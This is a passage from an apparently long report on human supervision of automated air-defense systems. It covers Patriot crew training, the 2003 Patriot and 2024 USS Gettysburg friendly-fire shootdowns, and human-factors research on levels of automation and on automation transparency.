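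What people practice may also matter. MITRE describes a 1963 experiment in which 68 students rehearsed all, parts or none of a task, and those who rehearsed the whole task did best. When the same researchers then tried a procedural task, the types of rehearsal did not rank as they had expected. For a Patriot crew, whole-task practice would mean running an engagement from the first radar track to the decision to fire. This is also the only way to practice keeping one's place, which was the pilots' main difficulty.

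Crews can practice some of this on their real equipment. With the weapons held, they could turn off automatic identification and label passing aircraft by hand. But in peacetime nearly every aircraft is friendly, so a crew that practiced only on real traffic would get used to finding no enemies. A simulator can supply the hostile aircraft, false tracks and saturation attacks missing from real traffic.

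Hawley doubts that simulators can solve the whole problem, because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to step in are also the hardest to reproduce. Routine sessions may maintain routine skills without developing the skills that extreme situations require. During tests of updated Patriot software, crews continued to make the kinds of mistakes seen in 2003, particularly when events did not go as planned.

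The pilot study gives this objection some support. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, and they handled the three failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that the airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a real benefit from the training.

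Crews' familiarity with scenarios is also a practical problem for instructors. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognize it and play to win. A crew that trained once a week would need about 17 new scenarios a year. Someone has to write each one to require a particular decision, and someone with recent experience has to judge how the crew handled it.

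The Defense Science Board, which advises the U.S. Defense Department, recommended that Patriot training include confusing scenarios with surprises. Hawley and Mares agree but warn against simply copying the events of 2003 into the simulator, because crews might learn to spot those faults and assume they had seen everything that could go wrong. The researchers would rather start with ordinary engagements and add more novelty as the crew improves, with an expert explaining after each session why a decision was right or wrong.

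This approach answers part of Hawley's objection, much as Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies would. If instructors vary the faults enough, crews may get used to checking a label against the aircraft's speed, height and route, which could help with a fault that no scenario included. Hawley and Mares base the proposal on research in other fields and do not report a trial with Patriot crews, so it is reasonable but still needs testing.

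Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's identification of a track, but had not made the training much longer or kept operators in their jobs long enough. More simulator time cannot fully make up for this, because good sessions depend on experienced instructors, and an organization that reassigns people early produces few of them.

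If the Army can't keep crews together, teaching people how to work in a crew may recover some of the loss. Airlines have long trained pilots to share information, divide up work and challenge each other's mistakes. Hawley and Mares cite Army aviation research in which this kind of training improved performance about as much as keeping crews together.

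## Evidence from deployed air-defense systems

Crews of deployed air-defense systems stand long watches with live weapons and face unplanned failures. The public record of their mistakes consists mainly of accident inquiries, interviews and insider testimony. Like the evidence from aviation accidents, these sources can show how trained people fail, but they include no comparison group and so cannot show how much the automation added to the risk.

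### What accident inquiries can show

Investigators work backward from a disaster, which exposes them to hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome makes some facts stand out that looked ordinary at the time, such as one "unknown" label among many.

Accidents usually have several causes. Suppose a crew with little training, a broken radio and a computer that shows a wrong label shoots down a friendly aircraft. That case cannot show whether better training alone would have prevented the shootdown.

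Some inquiries are also poor. GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, reviewed the Army's investigation of a 1991 incident in which U.S. ground troops fired on American engineers. GAO found that the first investigating officer had not been thorough, and that neither that officer nor a second one tried to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots. Secrecy further limits the evidence on air defense. The Army classified its boards' reports on the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and the Navy blacked out much of its report on a 2024 shootdown by the cruiser USS Gettysburg.

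Investigators can, however, collect equipment logs, radio calls and statements that show what people believed before they fired. They can use this evidence to avoid the circular reasoning that Flach and Billings criticized.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Both Patriot shootdowns happened during the invasion of Iraq. On March 22, 2003, a battery guarding an air base in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing the two people on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defense.

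The U.S. investigation found that the aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working. The Royal Air Force's board also pointed to a shortage of information in the control shelter. According to the summary of its findings in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace. A deliberate pause might also have allowed the system to correct its classification, or the crew to check the track by other means. More practice at manual engagements might have encouraged the crew to pause, but it would not have supplied the missing information.

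The second shootdown shows more about how people understand automation. After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a U.S. Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

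The director's order concerned the launchers rather than any particular target, but it released an engagement the computer had already chosen. The standby arrangement resembled management by consent because nothing could launch until a person acted, yet the director consented to this engagement without knowing it.

This was a failure of mode awareness, the knowledge of what mode the automation is in and what it will do next. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what that implied. A clearer display might have helped in the first case, and more practice in the second.

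The incident fits the part of out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity that concerns knowledge of the system. It does not fit the idea of a bored monitor who reacts too late, because the director was actively responding to an apparent attack. A simpler possible explanation is that the crews were using a procedure commanders had improvised after the first shootdown. People make mistakes with new procedures whether or not they have spent years monitoring automation.

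Hawley's two accounts describe different computer errors. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile, whereas the 2017 account describes a false track that did not correspond to any real object. An operator might catch a misclassification by comparing the aircraft's speed and height with its label, but to catch a false track the operator would have to doubt that anything was there. The later account is more detailed and explains how the missile came to hit the aircraft, but neither account reproduces the underlying data.

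The Army's board recommended that the director be officially reprimanded for not stopping the engagement after launch, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The dispute is about what Pew calls the obtainable ideal, which here means what anyone at that console could have known in time. Settling it would require knowing what the screens showed and how many seconds the director had to act, but Hawley gives neither.

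U.S. Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. This rate does not measure how often crews misjudged a track, because it excludes the friendly aircraft that they tracked and did not engage. There is also no group of engagements in semi-automatic mode to compare it with.

### Hawley's account of crew oversight

Hawley served as an air-defense officer in the early 1970s, before working on Patriot, and later led the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the 2003 shootdowns. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

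Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing knowledgeable people at the center and observing Patriot training. Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not to have another reconstruction of what each operator had done.

The team traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated functions without working out which tasks remained for the operator or whether a person could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. After the 1991 war, Patriot units developed a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators, who largely did what the Army had taught them.

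Hawley concludes from these findings that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. The design may give operators a veto, but they will not use it if they do not know enough to disagree with the computer. U.S. policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons. In Hawley's experience, officials have accepted that a system meets this requirement even when the control amounts to little more than "a warm body" at the console.

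Hawley is also unsure that training can solve the problem. After long experience with Patriot, Hawley no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and thinks reliable supervision may be too much to expect of people.

This testimony is less vulnerable to hindsight than most, because Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in 1992. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team said that Hawley's paper from that year had predicted everything that happened. But a warning that crews will trust automation too much fits many possible accidents. A prediction of which errors crews would make, or how often, would have been more impressive.

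When the 2004 assessment began, a general was also already speaking of operators' "absolute trust in automation", and the lead researcher was not surprised by the shootdowns. Both may have been right, but a team that started with these views might not have looked hard for other explanations. Hawley's published accounts include no measurements of what the two crews knew and no direct evidence that either crew's attention had faded during a long watch, although Vane's question led the Army to call the work the Patriot Vigilance project.

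Hawley's conclusion is best understood as being about human checks on the system. In the F-18 case, people did influence the outcome, since the missile would have stayed on its launcher if the director had said nothing. But no one both understood what the system was about to do and had reason to stop it.

The Army later added oversight of engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. During the war, the Air Force had reacted more drastically by forbidding Patriot units to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that war and, luckily, had no more ballistic missiles to intercept, so the restriction was never tested. It could have made crews safer or left them defenseless.

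### What Patriot soldiers consider their worst problems

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. Fifteen were operators averaging 2.9 years' experience, eight were trainers averaging 13 years, and four were evaluators averaging about 10. The other two, also trainers, explained how the problems fit into an air battle.

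The researchers chose eight problems from earlier research and wrote each on a card. The soldiers ranked the cards by how much each problem could harm a mission, from 8 for the most harmful to 1 for the least. The results exclude three participants, leaving 26 rankings.

| Problem | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 8 | 6.9 |
| Failing to understand and combine critical information to maintain situation awareness | 6 | 5.6 |
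| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 6 | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing and neglecting the rest | 5 | 4.8 |
| Not knowing what mode the system is in | 4 | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 4 | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 2 | 3.0 |
| Managing system settings and fire control at the same time | 2 | 2.8 |

The soldiers seemed to disagree with Hawley, since they ranked uncritical acceptance of the computer near the bottom. Most said their training had stressed this danger so strongly that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding to fire. This may be a real improvement since 2003, but the soldiers' reports, like self-ratings of awareness, miss mistakes that people never notice. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on the system, were more worried about uncritical acceptance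 than other soldiers were, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison.

The two views are also closer than they appear from the ranking. Soldiers explained that an operator who does not understand the system cannot recognize odd output, and so relies on the system. They may have ranked the cause first and one of its consequences near last. Hawley likewise attributes the failure of oversight to a lack of expertise.

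Soldiers ranked mode awareness only fifth, although a misunderstanding about modes led to the loss of the F-18. Some dismissed the problem because their training covered it, while others ranked it higher because it could cause fratricide. The ranking reflects soldiers' opinions about possible harm, not how often each problem occurs.

None of the eight cards mentioned skill decay or fading vigilance, so the ranking cannot show where soldiers would have placed them. Vigilance came up in the interviews, however. Operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment but rarely practice such long watches at home. The more experienced soldiers were aware that people may rely more on the automation as their vigilance declines.

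Soldiers also reported teaching themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment, when they had the time and access to study it. Monitoring may therefore weaken some abilities while giving motivated operators a chance to build others, a benefit that would not appear in an experiment where participants only watch.

The soldiers also disagreed about how evaluators judge situation awareness. Some said evaluators observed it directly during an exercise, while others said evaluators only inferred it, sometimes not until the discussion afterwards. If the latter are right, the Army may certify a crew without directly measuring what its members knew, and a crew that got the right result by following the computer could pass.

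### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the U.S. Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F fighter in the Red Sea. The fighter was from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was helping to protect. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second fighter and narrowly missed. Gettysburg's Aegis system can engage automatically under rules that the crew sets, but in this case people decided to fire.

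The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page report with many of its conclusions blacked out. The central finding is that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's combat information center, where the crew follows the battle on screens, could not help him regain it.

Several things had gone wrong before the fighters appeared. Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the group of ships but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that day's air strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. According to Shukla, all that reached the ship from the briefing was a couple of slides on paper, and the plan for the defending fighters was missing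 from them. The Houthis then struck back with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to defense.

The ship's equipment was also unreliable. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The system that sends coded challenges to identify friendly aircraft had failed an average of 11 times a day during the previous week, by Shukla's account, and five times in the last five hours. The crew did not report those five to the rest of the group. The cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

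Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but several were still flying, including the two fighters, which had been refueling other aircraft. At 23:23 by the Navy's clock, the cruiser detected two incoming tracks, which appeared on its screens as "unknown". The team "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to the report, as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Within one or two minutes, the crew fired the first missile in what they thought was self-defense, and they fired the second about 40 seconds later.

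The first fighter was then at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, configured for landing, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The people who could have identified the aircraft were on another ship. The case closely resembles the invented example in which the computer labels a returning fighter unknown, except that here the known faults were in the ship's equipment.

The investigators supported the phrase "low situational awareness" with specific facts. The crew did not know that friendly aircraft were still in the air, and the people on watch did not know that the identification system was failing. The report refers to an "expectation and false belief" that that system and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much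 on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

The people on watch seem to have trusted the system because nobody had told them it was failing eleven times a day, a rate that should have made anyone suspicious. Complacency is usually attributed to a long record of success, which this system did not have. Their trust points to a failure of communication within the crew as well as one of attention.

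The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. The Washington Times (2025) quotes their view that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Such judgments are easier to make afterwards. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in the preceding year or so, and the Navy group had been fighting off missiles and drones for hours, so the crew had good reason to expect another missile. The investigators acknowledged that some of the earlier decisions constraining the captain were beyond his control.

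The faulty identification system also explains only part of the shootdown. It failed eleven times a day, and the other failures did not end with a missile hitting a friendly aircraft. Navy officials told reporters that the software fault behind some of the trouble affected other ships too. The mistake apparently happened only because the failures coincided with a missing flight plan, an unexpected attack and a crew that did not know its colleagues well. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has also changed its training, so a fall in such incidents would not show which remedy had worked.

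### Was the captain out of the loop?

The simplest form of the out-of-the-loop account does not fit the Gettysburg case. The captain and two senior watch officers, not a computer, were deciding whether to engage, and they still misunderstood the situation. Requiring human approval for every launch would not have prevented either one, because humans approved both.

The out-of-the-loop account fits better if it also covers automation that gathers and analyzes information. Aegis had automated much of this work, and the crew acted on what it displayed. In the submarine experiments, people who made every decision themselves still knew less when a computer gathered and analyzed information for them. Something similar may have happened on Gettysburg, whose crew might have kept its own count of returning aircraft if it had not expected the system to identify them.

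The investigation cannot confirm this, because nobody knows how the same crew would have done with less automation. Without automatic tracking and identification, the crew might have known even less about what was in the air. Its trouble also came largely from information that never reached it, whereas the passive-processing explanation concerns people who fail to absorb information in front of them. The publicly released findings describe both faulty displays and clues the crew overlooked, so they do not cleanly separate the two problems.

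The clearest parallel with supervisory control is the group's "command by negation", rather than the captain's own decision. Under command by negation, subordinates act on their own judgment unless a superior countermands them. This is management by exception with human subordinates in the machine's role. The battle watch captain could have countermanded the engagement but gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of it, although a voice on the radio had called "Stop shooting at us."

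According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators thought that the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the second shot. They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. But if the second missile followed the first by only 40 seconds, anyone trying to stop it had less than that to understand the mistake and get an order through. Those 40 seconds were not enough, even though they are more than twice the veto period that Cummings and colleagues give for Patriot.

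Kaber and Endsley suggested that people also lose awareness when they watch a human colleague do the work, and the delay on Gettysburg is consistent with that. The delay could equally have come from reluctance to challenge a captain, which the Navy describes as a lack of "forceful backup". Either way, a supervisor can fail to veto another person's action in time, so automation cannot be the only cause of such failures.

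### The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, local time, during the war with Iran, friendly fire destroyed three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down the fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

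Within days, the Wall Street Journal attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, citing three people familiar with initial reports. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes similar reporting by Air & Space Forces Magazine that a single fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Many readers had taken "air defenses" to mean a ground-based system such as Patriot, which Kuwait owns.

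Later accounts vary in how firmly they attribute the three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated this as fact. A later version of the tally itself, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), lists the three aircraft only as lost to friendly fire over Kuwait and warns that attributions may change. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that experts who studied images of the incident thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the aircraft. In December 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses".

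A fighter is therefore the more likely source of the missiles, but no official finding has confirmed this. The reason for the misidentification is even less clear, and according to Valduga, public information had not fully explained it as of late September. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their raid on a U.S. base had caused the confusion. They had an obvious interest in taking credit and no evident way of knowing what the person who fired had seen.

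Some commentators drew conclusions before either government had explained how the shootdown occurred. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* appeared within days. Nothing published since shows that an automated system chose the targets or that an operator failed to stop such a system. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired all three missiles, the incident did not involve a crew supervising a ground-based system.

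## Intermediate levels of automation as a remedy

A Patriot crew may be too slow for a large attack if it approves every launch, but if it lets the computer fire, it has only seconds to notice a mistake. Since the 1990s, some researchers have looked for a way to divide the work between crew and computer that is fast enough and still leaves people able to step in.

### Sharing the work

According to Kaber and Endsley, designers usually consider only what the computer can do. They automate as much as possible, partly to save on staff, and leave the rest to the operator. Kaber and Endsley wanted designers to consider people's abilities too, both in normal operation and after a failure, and then assign each function to the human, the computer or both. They expected an intermediate level of automation to keep most of the benefits, including the computer's speed, with less loss of awareness. Operators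 who kept part of the work would stay more alert and catch poor automated decisions.

Endsley and Kiris found some support for this remedy, since participants who kept some control lost less awareness than those under full automation. Endsley and Kaber's box-clearing experiment supported it less. Students whose computer only helped carry out their decisions recovered better from failures than students who lined up boxes in advance, but they understood the situation less well than students whose computer shared or took over the decision-making. Keeping people involved seems to have protected their ability to take over but not their comprehension, even though, according to the theory, that ability depends on comprehension.

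### An intermediate level in a simulated plant

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues tested an intermediate level more directly in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015). Sixteen employees of Idaho National Laboratory, a U.S. nuclear research center, ran a simulated plant that mixed a fictional chemical for two customers. The participants had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. After a day of training, each person worked four sessions, spending 20 minutes at each level of automation in every session.

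In the manual condition, participants set every pump and valve themselves. In the intermediate condition, the computer warned them when a reading was about to leave its range and proposed a correction, which they could confirm or dismiss. This is management by consent, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. In the automatic condition, the computer ran everything and participants stepped in if it failed. A fourth condition let participants change the division of work during the task.

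Each 20-minute run included two changes to a customer's order and two pump faults. The table shows the average number of seconds per minute that at least one reading was out of range.

| Minute measured | Manual | Intermediate | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an order change | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| During the changeover | 10.6 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| After the changeover | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| After a pump fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 |

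At the intermediate level, people handled faults almost as well as people working manually and much better than people monitoring full automation. They kept most of automation's time savings only when they were less busy. Before an order change, the intermediate level saved 4.1 of the 5.7 seconds that full automation saved, or 72%. After the change, it saved only 1.3 of 7.0 seconds, or 19%, probably because several readings needed correcting at once and the operator had to read and answer each proposal. An air-defense crew would have the same difficulty in a heavy attack, when it most needs the computer's speed.

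Better awareness does not clearly explain the better response to faults. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked about recent events, participants scored 5.81 out of 6 in the manual condition, 5.74 at the intermediate level and 5.73 under full automation. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so the questions were unlikely to reveal a difference. Part of the delay under full automation may also have come from the extra step of switching a faulty pump to manual before adjusting it.

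### When more automation pays

Onnasch's team, which pooled the 18 experiments, rejected the advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because their results suggested that no degree was low enough to bring the benefit without drawbacks. If taking over after a failure is a serious concern, they recommended keeping people at least somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions. In practice this is close to what Kaber and Endsley recommended, but Onnasch's team did not claim that there is an ideal level.

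A middle level of automation can still be best despite a trade-off. If benefit and risk both rise linearly as automation increases, their difference is also linear, and the best level is at one extreme. A middle level can be best if most of the benefit comes from the first increases in automation, or most of the risk from the last ones. Onnasch's team acknowledged that an analysis based on rankings could not settle the question.

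A designer therefore has to estimate the sizes of the gain and the loss, and how often failures occur. Suppose an air-defense computer comes in two versions. With the less automated version, crews handle 90% of tracks correctly when the computer is right and 80% when it is wrong. With the more automated version, they handle 95% correctly when it is right but only 40% when it is wrong. More automation therefore gains 0.05 in normal use and loses 0.40 in a failure. If *p* is the share of tracks on which the computer fails, then:

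average gain = 0.05 × (1 − *p*) − 0.40 × *p*

The gain is zero when *p* = 0.05 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.11, so more automation reduces total errors only if the computer fails on less than about 11% of tracks. If it fails on 20 of 1,000 tracks, the more automated version prevents 49 errors among the other 980 and adds 8 among the 20. If it fails on 200, the more automated version prevents 40 errors and adds 80.

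This sum weights all errors equally. A routine error might waste a missile on a decoy, while an error after a failure might kill a friendly pilot. If an error after a failure does *k* times as much harm as a routine error, the break-even point becomes 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40 × *k*).

| Harm of an error after a failure, compared with a routine error | More automation pays while failures stay below |
|---|---|
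| One-tenth as much | 56% |
| The same | 11% |
| 10 times as much | 1.2% |
| 100 times as much | 0.12% |

When automation failures are rare but catastrophic, a computer that is right 99% of the time may still not be reliable enough to justify more automation. Against ballistic missiles, more automation could be worthwhile even with an unreliable computer if a routine error lets a warhead hit a crowded base and an automation failure means firing at a false track in empty sky. The same crew might therefore need different levels of automation for aircraft and for missiles.

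The numbers are also hard to obtain. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.12%, or about 1 in 800, testers would need around 2,400 consecutive representative tracks without a failure, but U.S. Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the entire 2003 war.

A designer also cannot assume that the loss stays at 0.40 as the computer improves, because people check a reliable machine less often. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, a presentation published by the Norwegian research organization SINTEF. As failures become rarer, the crew may get worse at handling those that remain, which would cancel part of the improvement.

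With the figures from the simulated plant, the same calculation makes the intermediate level the best choice only in a narrow set of cases. If a second out of range is equally bad after a fault and after an order change, full automation is best when faults make up less than 37% of events, manual work is best when they make up more than 52%, and the intermediate level is best in between. If faults made up 1% of events, the intermediate level would be best only if a second out of range after a fault did between about 58 and 107 times as much harm as one after an order change. These limits are rough, because the intermediate and manual results differed by little more than a second and came from 16 people. But the example shows that an intermediate level can have middling results in every condition and still rarely be the best choice.

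### The "dangerous middle ground"

Hawley describes current automation as stuck on a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. The computer is not reliable enough to work unsupervised, and people cannot supervise it well enough to catch its mistakes. This is not a rejection of intermediate levels of automation, since Patriot's automatic mode is on the middle ground even though it is near the top of most scales of automation. A system can leave the middle ground only by becoming reliable enough to need no supervisor or by going back to manual control.

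Hawley expects weapons to stay at intermediate levels of automation for the foreseeable future and to keep having accidents like those of 2003. He calls these "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that are bound to happen because the parts of a complex system interact in unexpected ways.

Hawley also complains that Patriot's automatic mode has too few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the computer's logic during an engagement. He is in effect asking for a role between full control and a last-second veto. For example, an operator could let the computer keep engaging missiles but require it to wait for approval on any track with conflicting evidence about its identity. The crew would then decide whether to fire on the returning fighter with the broken transponder.

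Extra ways to intervene help only if the crew understands them. In 2003, commanders improvised one by putting the launchers on standby, and the tactical director released a missile unintentionally. Each additional way to intervene also gives operators another setting to remember.

The strongest case for high automation is a saturation attack. Hawley warns that people who approve each step, or who supervise too closely because they distrust the computer, could be overwhelmed. Suppose 20 missiles arrive together, the crew has 60 seconds to launch against them all, and each approval takes 6 seconds. The crew could approve only 10 launches, so the other 10 missiles would get through no matter how well they understood the situation.

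The crew could instead approve the whole raid at once. A person would still judge whether the attack was real, and the computer would handle the individual launches. This would guard against a false alarm but would not save a friendly aircraft that the computer wrongly included in the raid. The screening computer that Chinnis and colleagues tested divided the work differently, leaving only the doubtful cases to a person. In both schemes the designer chooses which cases people should decide, whereas Endsley and Kaber's ten levels specify who performs each function in every case.

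Hawley also criticizes how the U.S. military buys such systems. The military usually writes detailed requirements first and then moves in one direction through development, testing and fielding, a process he calls an "irreversible waterfall". Designers therefore have to fix the division of labor before they have seen a crew use it.

### Does the scale mislead designers?

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask which level is best. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the U.S. Defense Department stop using levels of autonomy. The board had studied unmanned vehicles, mainly aircraft, and thought the military was underusing what computers could already do.

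According to the board, Sheridan's scale was a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The armed services had turned it into a development plan, as if a vehicle worked at one level for a whole mission and each higher level were the next goal. In practice, a system performs many functions at once, and a person may control some while the computer controls others. Developers who aimed for a level concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the tasks needed to coordinate the mission, so the military had to add staff to do them.

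The board instead wanted designers to examine who at each rank uses the automation, how the division of work changes over a mission, and what is lost with each choice. One of its trade-offs is between following a plan efficiently and noticing when the plan no longer fits. For a Patriot battery, designers would ask both how quickly the system can engage a track that meets its criteria and how anyone would discover that the criteria were wrong for a damaged friendly aircraft returning to base. The board offered its framework as a starting point. Designers can use it to ask better questions, but not to predict how much awareness operators will lose with a given choice.

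Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, make a more basic objection. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the kind of list that designers have used to divide work since the 1950s. Such lists assume that a computer can take over a task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. A Patriot crew in automatic mode has new work to do, because it has to keep track of modes, anticipate the software and judge labels it did not choose. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

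This is a sound warning against choosing a level of automation from a table. It applies less to experiments, which can measure the new work that automation creates. For example, the students in Endsley and Kaber's experiment slowed down when they had to generate options jointly with the computer, which a list of human and machine strengths would not have predicted.

Jamieson and Skraaning add evidence from people who tried to apply the levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger said that an industry group had spent five or six meetings reviewing two of the best-known scales. He asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence, but it fits the experience of the airlines that dropped their scales of automation levels. The car industry, by contrast, has adopted its own scale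 for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that it omits automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which can both take over part of the driving.

They also list questions that arose when they helped plan highly automated nuclear plants and that research on levels of automation did not answer. One was whether operators should deal with many separate automatic devices or with a single program that serves as the interface to them all. Another was whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should see the exchange. The second question matters in air defense too. If only one person in the shelter sees why the computer has changed a label, the crew member with the relevant radio report may never connect that report to the change.

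Kaber, who helped devise the ten levels, concedes that results have been inconsistent. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber still finds the levels useful and would keep them until researchers have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that has predicted poorly is not worth keeping just because nobody has replaced it. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design.

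A designer who accepts most of the criticism still faces the choice that the scale describes. Under any framework, someone has to decide whether the system may launch a missile without a person's approval. The critics' best point is that most of the design work remains after that decision.

### Showing the automation's reasoning

Some researchers would keep the division of work between operator and automation and change what the operator sees. This approach, called automation transparency, means designing displays so that people can directly observe what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and why. Wickens described it as a possible "free lunch" in a presentation for NASA. Kaber's slides for a meeting in Norway, published by SINTEF (2018), describe a study of transparency as a design principle for controlling unmanned vehicles.

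Designers can choose how much of the computer's reasoning to show. For the returning fighter, a basic display would show only that the computer intends to engage the track. A more detailed display would add the reasons, such as the missing transponder reply and the course toward the airfield. The most detailed would also show the predicted outcome if the crew lets the engagement proceed.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic tests, three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. The first two experiments concerned automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. Making this automation visible improved the crews' performance. In the third, the automation took control of the plant and carried out procedures, and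 showing what it was doing on separate displays did not improve performance.

Patriot's automatic mode has more in common with the third experiment, because its computer carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal. The result is therefore a reason for caution about transparency in Patriot, but it does not show that transparency cannot work there. The third experiment used a different kind of display and automation, and either could explain the result. For example, crews may need to look away from the plant to read a separate display, whereas they would already be looking at the valve if the signal were on it.

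Other experiments suggest that the kind of explanation and its timing matter. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), people used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions between simulated ships. They followed its advice more and did better when the instructions explained beforehand which features of the situation the aid considered. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation did not help, which matches the earlier finding by Tatasciore and colleagues with unmanned vehicles. Teaching a Patriot crew how the software scores tracks may therefore help more than adding another number to the screen, particularly when the crew has only 15 seconds to read it.

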